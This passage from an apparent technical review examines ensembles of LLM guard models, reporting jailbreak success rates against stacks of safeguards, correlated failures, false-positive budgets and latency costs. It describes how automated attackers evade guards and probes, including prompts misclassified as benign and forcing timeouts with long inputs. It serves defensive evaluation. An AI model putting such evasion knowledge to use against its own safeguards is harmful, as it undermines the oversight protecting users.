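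An attacker can easily evade a classifier that relies heavily on a few features by changing those features, which is one reason to expect ensembles to help. In *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) examined whether ensembles of linear spam filters spread their weight more evenly when the members are trained on different samples of the data or different subsets of the features. A companion paper, *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments* (2010), says only that its results give "some hints" that such ensembles are useful. The later *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks* (2015) combines ordinary classifiers with ones that learn only what legitimate samples look like, and reports better security against evasion in spam and malware detection. The second kind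 of classifier can flag an input that is unlike anything legitimate, even if it doesn't resemble a known attack. Most guard models have no equivalent, because developers train them to separate harmful from harmless examples.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known negative result in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They studied defences against adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier err. Two of the defences combined components chosen to complement each other. In its designers' own test, one of these was 99.74% accurate against an attacker who didn't know about it. He and colleagues attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked and fooled it on every image they tried, using alterations that were still small.

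They also combined three separately developed detectors under the any-flag rule. Fooling the undefended classifier took an average alteration of 0.11 on their scale. With all three detectors, it took 0.18, which was still imperceptible. To find out why the ensemble added so little, they built images to fool one detector at a time and tested them on the other two. The detectors are named after the first authors of their papers.

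| Images built to fool | Also fooled Gong | Also fooled Metzen | Also fooled Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

Feinman's detector added almost nothing to either of the others. Gong's and Metzen's look like a more useful pair, since each caught about half of the images built to fool the other. But an attacker who targeted all three detectors together could still fool them with a slightly larger alteration. A test using only images built to fool a single detector would therefore have been misleading, because it would have suggested that a second detector halves the attacker's success.

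Text is harder to adjust in small steps than an image, and a real attacker may not know which guards an operator runs, so the results of He and colleagues don't give a figure for guard ensembles. Still, anyone can download most open guards, so an operator shouldn't count on keeping the ensemble's behaviour secret. *ATHENA* (2020), which also studied image defences, argues for combining many weak ones, on the grounds that sets of two or three are rarely effective against every type of attacker. Most proposed guard ensembles have about two or three members.

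### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

In their study of layered safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "do these two defences fail together?" can mean three things:

- **Separate vulnerability:** If an attacker targets each defence separately, do the same harmful requests get past both? The attacker may use a different prompt for each defence.
- **Failure on the same prompt:** If both defences receive an identical prompt, do both fail? The joint miss formula for two guards describes this quantity.
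- **Assembled success:** If the attacker targets the complete system, how many harmful requests get through?

They admit that an earlier version of their own work measured separate vulnerability but described it as failure on the same inputs.

None of these predicts another. For example, suppose guard A can't read Welsh, guard B can't read Basque, and both are otherwise perfect. An attacker who targets them separately can get every request past each one, so separate vulnerability is total. But the guards never fail on the same prompt, so the assembled pair may let nothing through. Now suppose that neither guard can read Breton either, and that the test set contains no Breton. The two measured quantities don't change, but an attacker can get every request past the assembled pair.

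In a mixed stack, results from testing each safeguard separately may also stop applying when one safeguard rewrites the prompt for the next. Guards that only read and classify the same text don't interfere with each other this way. For these guards, there is a gap between how often they fail on shared test prompts and how often an assembled attack succeeds because the attacker picks the prompts.

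### Seven safeguards and two attackers

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on a stack of seven safeguards, only one of which is a guard model. The stack blocks a request if any safeguard blocks it. They mainly targeted Vicuna 7B, an open chat model with weak safety training, because defences have to fail sometimes before anyone can measure whether they fail together. They repeated the tests on Llama 2 7B, which refuses far more readily.

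The test used 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, with three independent runs of each attack. There were two different automated attackers, both with knowledge of the defence. The first went through a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, and the second only 24. An attack counted as successful if an automated grader found that it had drawn a harmful answer past the defence. The table gives success rates on Vicuna, with 300 attempts per cell.

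| Defence | How it works | First attacker | Second attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | Flags text that the target model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Flags odd-looking text without using a model | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the target's internal activity | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the target's activity at an earlier stage | 75% | 21% |
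| Refusal-priming prompt | Instructs the target in a way that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Takes a majority over answers to altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model (8B) | Classifies prompts and responses | 3% | 19% |

The guard provided nearly all the protection against the first attacker. Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference, although some had done well on easier inputs. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 requests in their original wording but none of the first attacker's 300 prompts. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt in one set of simpler attacks but none of the first attacker's.

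The second attacker got six times as many requests past the guard as the first, even though it had a thirtieth of the search budget and did much worse against every other defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard classified the first attacker's prompts as jailbreak attempts but often classified the second's as benign. Three earlier sets of prompts, including the first attacker's, hadn't revealed this weakness, because the guard had blocked 96% to 98% of the prompts in them.

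The second attacker failed in 81% of its attempts against the guard and 78% with no defence, so they are too generous in citing the 81% as evidence that the guard isn't useless. The guard's real benefit may be larger than three percentage points, because searches against a defence received more effort than searches against the bare model. The refusal-priming prompt was the best defence against the second attacker but had been worthless against the first, so an operator who tested with only one attacker would have kept a different safeguard depending on which one they used.

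The two attackers also beat the guard on mostly different requests. Only the first attacker succeeded on 6 of the 300 attempts, only the second succeeded on 55, and both succeeded on 3. Someone who could use both methods would have succeeded on 21%.

### The control with no defence

Before comparing pairs of safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how similar the results would be if the safeguards did nothing. They ran the first attacker repeatedly against undefended Vicuna and calculated φ between runs, based on which requests succeeded. φ was 0.56, 0.64 and 0.66 for the three pairs of runs, an average of 0.62. With no safeguard present, this correlation can only come from the requests, the attacker and the grader.

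Among the fifteen pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair could be distinguished from the control, which was two runs of the same attack on a model with no defence, so these values are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses. Only five pairs exceeded the control, by at most 0.026, while the uncertainty interval for a typical pair was 0.34 wide. The second attacker led to the same conclusion, with a control of 0.30 and a largest excess of 0.03.

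The safeguards still don't fail independently, since their average φ is 0.59. Most of this correlation reflects the difference between easy and hard requests, the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described for software. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded without a defence lowered the average φ to 0.17. The remaining correlation might come from something the safeguards share, but the study can't show that.

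The control also showed that some safeguards weren't doing anything. In a separate test, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so both passed on Vicuna's own answers. This gave the pair a φ of 1, which would normally mean that two safeguards share every blind spot.

A high block rate can be misleading. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but almost the same attacks succeeded with it as without it (φ = 0.97), because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A second guard model could likewise look valuable because it flags many attacks that the protected model would have refused.

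### Why strong members hide their correlation

Under the first attacker, the guard's φ with the other safeguards was only 0.01 to 0.11. These low values don't establish that the guard is a diverse partner for them, because φ can't be high when two members let through very different shares of attacks. The guard let through 3% and the likelihood filter 72%, which limits their φ to 0.11. Their measured φ was also 0.11, so the filter caught essentially none of the requests that got past the guard.

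φ is also unstable when there are so few failures. If about nine of 300 attacks succeed, moving one or two of those successes can change φ completely. If a member never fails, φ is undefined. On Llama 2, where the guard let through about 1% of attacks, φ between its repeated runs was −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70.

Weak attacks cause the same problem. The first attacker succeeded on only about 15% of requests against undefended Llama 2, and the control ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. After two runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed had a control of 0.50 that no pair of safeguards exceeded, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. A third run lowered the average to 0.30 and removed that support, so two runs are too few to set a baseline.

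Shared failures are hardest to measure among good guards, which are the ones an operator most wants in an ensemble. A stronger attacker makes them easier to measure because it produces more failures to compare.

### What got past the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then used the first attacker against whole stacks. They compared the measured success rate with a prediction based on the separate tests. The prediction counts a request as getting through a stack only if it got past every member when each was attacked alone.

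| Stack | Target | Measured | Predicted | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | Vicuna | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard | Vicuna | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | Vicuna | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two probes | Vicuna | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | Vicuna | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | Vicuna | 66% | 59% | 65% |
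| All seven | Llama 2 | 0% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Six, without the guard | Llama 2 | 6% | 1% | 5% |

In every comparison with enough successes to be informative, more attacks got through than the separate results predicted. None of the four pairs did better than its best member. On Vicuna, the six safeguards without the guard improved on their best member by about 7 points, rather than the predicted 17. Adding these six to the guard brought no detectable improvement over the guard alone.

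Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. Randomness in the attacks seems to explain it at least as well. Each separate test is one run of an attack that doesn't always find a working prompt, and the prediction counts a request only if every run succeeded. Two runs against Vicuna with no defence each succeed on 74% of requests, but with a φ of 0.62 both succeed on only 67%. This 7-point gap, which arises with no safeguards to interact, is about the same as the gaps for the four pairs. The likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic blocked almost none of these prompts, so testing that pair amounted to attacking the undefended model again.

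The effect grows with the number of tests combined. Under the study's model of how requests vary in difficulty, six runs against the undefended model would all succeed on roughly half of the requests. The gap between 57% and 47% is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards undermined one another, though two safeguards in the stack change how the target responds and may have interacted. Either way, an operator who combines separate attack results will probably overestimate the protection.

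Comparing separate attacks can also mislead when one search finds better prompts than the other. On Llama 2, attacks succeeded on 50% of requests with the perturbation aggregator in place and on 15% with no defence. Most of the difference arose because the search against the aggregator found better prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave those prompts to the undefended model, 42% of them worked.

These results are limited to single-message attacks on two small, old chat models, and the automated grader was unreliable on close cases. A human annotator's labels raised the success rates slightly but didn't change the conclusion about pairs. The assembled results in the table also come from the first attacker, against which the guard happened to be strong, so they don't show how the full stack would do against the second.

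### The missing test

Alotaibi and Ahmed's study can't show whether a second guard from another family would have stopped the attacks that got past the first. It might have stopped them if the first guard failed because of gaps in its own training, but it could easily have missed them too if the prompts looked benign. Even on fixed test sets, general-purpose judges from different developers miss many of the same harmful actions.

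Proposals for guard ensembles don't fill this gap. AEGIS and R²-Guard combine guards, and *DualBreach* (2025), a paper mainly about attacks, proposes a learned combination of five guardrails. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, such work assumes that guards that look different fail on different inputs, without measuring whether they do.

A direct test would pair one guard with a second guard from the same family, then pair the original with an equally accurate guard from a different family. Researchers would set the thresholds so that both pairs flag the same share of harmless traffic, then have the same attackers put equal effort into attacking each pair as a whole. If the mixed pair let through fewer attacks, the difference in family would be a plausible reason. Repeating the test with several pairs would show whether the result depended on one unusually good guard.

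Such a test needs more attempts than most studies make. If the first guard lets through 3% of attacks, detecting whether adding a second guard halves that rate takes about 1,500 independent attempts per system, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. If the first guard lets through 19%, detecting a halving takes about 200. Repeated attempts at the same request provide less information, so adding new requests is better than rerunning old ones.

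### Testing an ensemble before deployment

Before guard models existed, *Security evaluation of pattern classifiers under attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) proposed a framework for testing a defence under attack at the design stage, and reported that the results led to better design choices in three applications. A guard ensemble should be tested as an assembled system, with its real thresholds, combination rule and protected model. If some of the safeguards alter the prompt, changing their order can make it a different system.

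Separate tests are still useful for finding members that do nothing, such as the likelihood filter against the first attacker. An operator can then compare the full ensemble with its best member, giving the attacker equal effort against each. If the ensemble is no better, the extra members add only drawbacks. These may be considerable, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack also refused more harmless requests than its members' separate results implied. A run with no defence is just as important, because it shows how many of the blocked attacks would have failed anyway.

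An evaluation should include more than one kind of attacker. In *SoK* (2025), a review of jailbreak guardrails, attacks on a Vicuna model protected by Meta's Prompt Guard succeeded between 0% and 98% of the time, depending on the type of attack. In Xin and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 as the target, OpenAI's moderation service let through 14% of the prompts from one attack and 76% from another. The worst result is more informative than the average, which hides this variation, because a real attacker can use whichever type of attack works best.

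Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always reporting the stack, the attacker and the target together. "The guard lets through 3% of attacks" is misleading without those details. The 8B guard on Vicuna, for example, let through 3% of attacks from the first attacker, which considered about 720 prompts per request, and 19% from the second, which considered 24. The full stack on Llama 2 stopped all 300 attempts, which they report as no successful attack found within their search budget, since a longer search or another attacker might still have found one.

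## False positives and latency

An extra guard can block harmless requests and delay every user even if it never stops an attack. The refusal counts below come from Alotaibi and Ahmed's mixed stack, which contains only one guard model. The running times come from dedicated guards that researchers timed individually, so the ensemble totals are calculated rather than measured.

### A false-positive budget

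In the earlier voting example, three independent guards that each flagged 2% of harmless prompts together blocked 5.9% under the any-flag rule. Someone who sends 20 harmless prompts a day would then hit at least one wrongful block on about 70% of days, compared with 33% with a single guard. In practice the number of blocks would depend on what people ask about, so a nurse who asks about overdoses would see many more than someone who asks for recipes.

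An operator can instead fix the ensemble's total false positive rate. To keep it at 2%, each of three independent guards can flag only a share f of harmless prompts, where 1 − (1 − f)³ = 2%, so f is about 0.67%. Reaching that rate requires raising every guard's threshold, which lowers recall. For example, if a guard catches 90% of harmful prompts while flagging 2% of harmless ones, and its scores for the two kinds of prompt follow normal curves with equal spread, it catches only about 81% of harmful prompts when it flags 0.67% of harmless ones.

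An ensemble catches fewer harmful prompts when its guards miss the same ones, but overlap in false positives makes the false-positive budget easier to meet, because two flags on one harmless prompt cause only one block. Guards that flag the same harmless prompts therefore don't need their individual false-positive rates lowered as much.

The table shows how much this helps with two such guards. The total false positive rate is 2% in every row, and φ for misses is 0.43 in every pair.

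| System | Each guard's false positives | Each guard's misses | Joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 2.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Two guards, independent false positives | 1.0% | 15.6% | 8.1% |
| Two guards, φ of 0.43 for false positives | 1.3% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Two guards, identical false positives | 2.0% | 10.0% | 4.9% |

If the two guards' false positives are independent, the second guard's wrongful blocks offset most of its benefit. An operator can't choose the overlap in misses and the overlap in false positives separately. A guard with different training data will probably miss different harmful prompts, but it will probably also block different harmless ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the same point about diverse ensemble members.

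The guards don't need equal shares of the false-positive budget. Suppose that lowering guard A's threshold enough to wrongly block 100 more prompts also catches 20 harmful prompts that the other guards pass, while doing the same with guard B catches only 5. The operator should then lower A's threshold and raise B's until allowing 100 more false positives from either guard would catch the same number of additional harmful prompts.

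### What seven safeguards refused

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their seven safeguards, first separately and then as a complete stack, on two sets of harmless prompts. One set has 100 harmless counterparts to the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The other has 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound toxic. The researchers counted a false refusal whenever a safeguard blocked a prompt or the protected model, Vicuna, refused it.

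| System | Matched prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna with no safeguard | 8% | 16% |
| Likelihood filter | 8% | 16% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% | 17% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 20% | 31% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model (8B) | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, union of separate refusals | 60% | 90% |
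| All seven, if refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| All seven, assembled | 83% | 99.5% |

Both sets consist of prompts chosen to be difficult, so these rates would be far too high for ordinary traffic. The differences between the last three rows are more useful.

The union, which counts every prompt that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone, is 60%. It would be 81% if the safeguards refused prompts independently, so they refused many of the same ones. Much of that overlap comes from Vicuna itself, because every safeguard's rate includes the refusals Vicuna makes anyway, and the independence calculation counts those seven times. Counting them once lowers the independent figure to about 68%, assuming that each safeguard's total includes the same eight refusals. The safeguards' own refusals therefore do overlap, but modestly.

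Overlap between safeguards limits how many refusals each new one adds. Alone, the guard model leaves 26 of the 100 matched prompts unanswered. Adding it to the other six safeguards raises the number of prompts refused by at least one safeguard only from 56 to 60, because the other six had already refused 22 of those 26.

The assembled stack lost this advantage. It refused all 60 prompts that at least one safeguard had refused alone, plus 23 that none had. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the 23 extra refusals to the two members that change how Vicuna generates its answer, the priming prompt and the aggregator. Together, they may turn an answer into a refusal when neither would do so alone. The guard model is an unlikely cause, because the stack still refused 82 of the 100 prompts without it.

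Guards that only read and classify the same text can't affect each other's results. Under the any-flag rule, the ensemble blocks all the prompts that at least one guard would flag on its own, and only those prompts. An operator can therefore run each guard once on a sample of harmless prompts, save the scores, and calculate the ensemble's false positive rate for any set of thresholds without running them again. This works only if the guards receive the same text in the test and in deployment.

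The protected model's own refusals also limit what such a test can show. Llama 2 refused half of the matched prompts with no safeguards and every prompt in both sets with all seven.

### Thresholds don't carry over between datasets

Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe's threshold to block 1% of 805 general instructions. At that threshold, the probe blocked 26% of the matched harmless prompts and 15% of the OR-Bench prompts.

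The probes seem to respond partly to topic or style. The early-layer probe separated two harmless collections more reliably than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Given a random prompt from each harmless collection, it would score the one from a particular collection higher 87% of the time. Given a harmful and a harmless prompt, it would score the harmful one higher only 64% of the time.

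Guard models have a similar problem to these probes, since their calibration also varies widely between datasets. A threshold from a model card or a public benchmark is therefore only a starting point. The operator should set the threshold using harmless prompts from the product's own traffic, check the false positive rate separately for each language and type of user, and recheck it when the traffic changes.

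Setting the threshold on raw traffic is a mistake. If 1% of prompts are harmful, the highest-scoring 0.67% of all traffic will be mostly harmful prompts, so a threshold that flags that share will be much too high. The guard in the example above would then flag only 0.09% of harmless prompts and catch about 59% of harmful ones, instead of the 81% it could catch at the allowed false-positive rate. Someone has to label the high-scoring prompts before the threshold is set.

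The sample also needs to be large. With 805 prompts, a 1% rate means about eight flagged prompts, and the 95% interval is roughly 0.4% to 2%. With 10,000 harmless prompts, a measured rate of 0.67% has an interval of about 0.5% to 0.85%.

### Waiting for the slowest guard

When guards run one after another, their running times add up. If they run in parallel on separate hardware, the total time is that of the slowest guard, so adding a faster one doesn't make users wait longer.

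Each guard added in parallel makes slow responses more common. A guard exceeds its 99th-percentile latency on 1% of requests. With three guards whose delays are independent, about 3% of requests (1 − 0.99³) wait for at least one slow guard. If the delays have a common cause, such as a burst of traffic or one very long prompt, the share is closer to 1%. To keep the share at 1% with independent delays, the operator would have to allow for each guard's 99.67th-percentile latency.

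The voting rule also affects latency. Under the any-flag rule, the system can block a prompt as soon as one guard flags it, but can't pass a prompt until all three have answered. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so nearly every request waits for the slowest guard. A majority vote can stop once two guards agree. If all three pass a prompt, a single slow guard causes no delay, and only about 0.03% of such requests have two slow guards at once.

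Most operators set a time limit, after which the system decides without any missing verdicts. If the limit is each guard's 99th-percentile latency and a missing verdict counts as a flag, the system blocks about 3% of harmless prompts just because a guard was slow, which exceeds the 2% budget. If a missing verdict counts as a pass, the remaining guards decide, and an attacker may be able to make the slowest guard time out by sending very long prompts. Counting it as a pass is easier to justify for a chat message than for an agent's request to delete files.

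Input checks can often run while the protected model is working. SelfDefend, one of the guardrails tested in *SoK*, has a second copy of a language model examine the prompt while the protected model processes it, and adds negligible delay. The system only has to hold back the answer until the check finishes. However, this approach wastes computation on prompts that the guard blocks, and with agents the system must hold back actions as well as text.

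### Checking streamed answers

The delay from output checks is harder to hide because chat products usually show an answer as the model writes it, while most guards classify finished text. An operator can hold the whole answer until the guards have checked it, check it in pieces, or use a guard that classifies the text token by token.

*ADTGuard* (2026) gives timings for a safeguard that monitors an answer during generation. The protected model was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model running on an A800 GPU. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens took 19.3 seconds without the safeguard and 21.7 seconds with it, an increase of 12%, or about 2.3 ms per output token. The increase per token was about the same for other input lengths.

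Holding back the whole answer would have made the user wait the 19.3 seconds it took to generate, plus the guards' running time. Checking every 50 tokens would show the first text after about a second. But that takes 21 checks for one answer, or 63 with three guards, and each check may have to process all the text so far to classify the latest piece.

Checking an answer repeatedly also makes a false positive more likely. If the system stops an answer at the first flag, a guard that checks a harmless answer at 21 points has 21 chances to stop it. The operator should therefore set thresholds by the share of complete answers the system interrupts, not by the share of partial answers it flags.

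### Measured running times

Published latencies for the same guard vary widely. *DeepContext* (2026), which presents a rival detector, reports an average of 64 ms per conversation turn for the 8B Qwen3Guard. Zaratiana and colleagues measured 426 ms for the same model on an A100, even with short inputs. Arora (2025), in *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*, found that a Qwen3Guard model added 1 to 1.5 seconds in a real deployment. Hardware, serving software, prompt length and network delays can contribute to these differences, so latencies from different sources are a poor basis for choosing between guards.

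Latency rises further when a server is busy. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard Multilingual 8B V1 NIM Performance* reports how one guard on a single A100 slows down as it handles more requests at once. The last column is the number of simultaneous requests divided by the average latency.

| Simultaneous requests | Average latency | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 ms | 7 |
| 5 | 272 ms | 18 |
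| 25 | 958 ms | 26 |
| 50 | 1,922 ms | 26 |
| 100 | 3,562 ms | 28 |

Going from one concurrent request to five doubles the wait but lets the GPU do two and a half times as much work per second. Beyond 25, the GPU is close to its limit, and extra requests mostly queue. Latency measured on an idle server is therefore a poor estimate of latency at peak hours.

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis, measures latency on idle servers. It covers guards built on Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Granite, Mistral and gpt-oss. Each guard classified the same 450 prompts, one at a time, on B200-class GPUs, and Artificial Analysis timed them on the serving machine. This makes the self-hosted guards' latencies comparable but leaves out queues and network delays. The exception is OpenAI's moderation service, which Artificial Analysis had to time over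 the internet.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, compared guard models in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guards were among those tested, and says it did the analysis independently. It reports recall and the share of safe prompts allowed as separate figures, which is more useful for an ensemble than F1. It tested only prompts, so its latencies don't cover the longer texts that output guards read.

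*SoK*, the 2025 review of jailbreak guardrails, measured the delay each guardrail adds to harmless prompts on H800 GPUs. The original Llama Guard and Prompt Guard added a negligible amount, and most others added no more than half a second. GuardReasoner was the slowest when checking prompts, and reasoning guards like it also used the most GPU memory. But GuardReasoner had the lowest average attack success rate with Llama 3 as the protected model, at 13.5%. WildGuard, which doesn't reason first, was close behind at 14.3%, so reasoning added little protection there.

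GuardReasoner looks much faster in its developers' own tests. Liu and colleagues report 35.8 ms per query on an H100, compared with 13.9 ms for a version trained without reasoning. But GuardReasoner writes 260 tokens per query, and finishing a single query in 35.8 ms would require more than 7,000 tokens a second, so the figure must be the total time divided by the number of queries processed together. An operator can reasonably use it to estimate how many GPUs they need, but it doesn't measure how long a user waits.

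NVIDIA also reports latency for a stack of its guardrails. The first layer added about half a second, later layers added very little, and throughput fell by 13%, from 112.9 to 98.7 tokens per second. Running the guards in parallel would produce this pattern. The tests covered content safety, topic control and jailbreak detection, so the layers probably did different jobs, and the results don't show how running several model families on the same job would affect speed.

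### Memory and shared computation

Each guard in a mixed ensemble needs its own weights in memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, an 8B guard takes about 16 GB. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) gives measurements for older guards on a V100, a GPU with 32 GB:

| Guard | Memory | Latency | Prompts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (encoder) | 0.4 GB | 12 ms | 143 |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.7 GB | 18 ms | 55 |
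| Llama Guard 2 | 16.1 GB | 141 ms | 7.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 16.3 GB | 950 ms | 1.4 |

Llama Guard and Granite Guardian together need slightly more than the GPU's 32 GB of memory. They use almost the same amount of memory, but screening 100 prompts a second would take 14 of these GPUs for Llama Guard and 70 for Granite Guardian. Adding the BERT classifier to either would take almost no extra GPU resources.

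Guards from the same family can sometimes share a base model. If a developer builds each guard as a small set of extra weights on that model, a server can keep one copy of the base in memory and switch between the sets. Guards from different families each need their own base model in memory. Their tokenizers and layers also differ, so each guard has to process every prompt without reusing another's intermediate results.

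Guard models from different families can come from the same supplier. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a guard that the company fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 3, while NVIDIA's older Nemotron Safety Guard uses Llama 3.1. An operator could run both with one company's serving software, but training data from the same company might make their errors more alike.

### A budget for three families

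Suppose an operator wants to screen 20 prompts a second with Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian 3.3 under the any-flag rule. *DeepContext* reports average latencies for all three in a single comparison. The memory column is based on two bytes per parameter. The last column is only a rough guide, based on the assumption that all three slow down under load in the same proportion as NVIDIA's guard did when it went from one request to five.

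| Guard | Weights | One request at a time | Five at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 24 GB | 43 ms, 23 per second | 86 ms, 58 per second |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 16 GB | 64 ms, 16 per second | 128 ms, 39 per second |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 16 GB | 125 ms, 8 per second | 250 ms, 20 per second |
| All three in parallel | 56 GB | 125 ms, 8 per second | 250 ms, 20 per second |

Three GPUs, one for each guard, can barely handle the load, with a delay of about 250 ms. The real average would be a little higher, because another guard will sometimes be slower than Granite Guardian. There is also no room for growth, since by the same scaling, 25 simultaneous requests would raise capacity only to about 28 prompts a second and increase the delay to almost 0.9 seconds.

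All the weights would fit on one 80 GB card, but the guards would then have to share its processor. Even when the card handles one request at a time, each could take up to 232 ms, the sum of the three latencies. The card would handle far fewer than 20 prompts a second.

Screening answers in a separate call doubles the number of checks and takes about three more GPUs. Artificial Analysis points out that one call can judge a prompt and its answer together. This avoids the extra calls, but the system can no longer stop a harmful prompt before the protected model answers it.

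The false positive limit is the harder part of the budget to meet. At 20 prompts a second, the system receives about 1.7 million a day. If 1% are harmful, a total false positive rate of 2% would block about 34,000 harmless prompts a day, and a rate of 5.9% would block about 100,000. Meta's own test found an 11% false positive rate for Llama Guard 4 on English responses. If the rate on this traffic were similar, Llama Guard alone would exceed the budget several times over, and the operator would have to raise its threshold before adding a second guard.

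Granite Guardian is the obvious candidate for removal, because dropping it would cut the delay from 250 ms to 128 ms, free one GPU, and allow each remaining guard to flag about 1% of harmless prompts instead of 0.67%. It is worth keeping only if it catches enough harmful prompts that the other two would miss even at the 1% rate. The operator can test this by running all three on the same labelled traffic.
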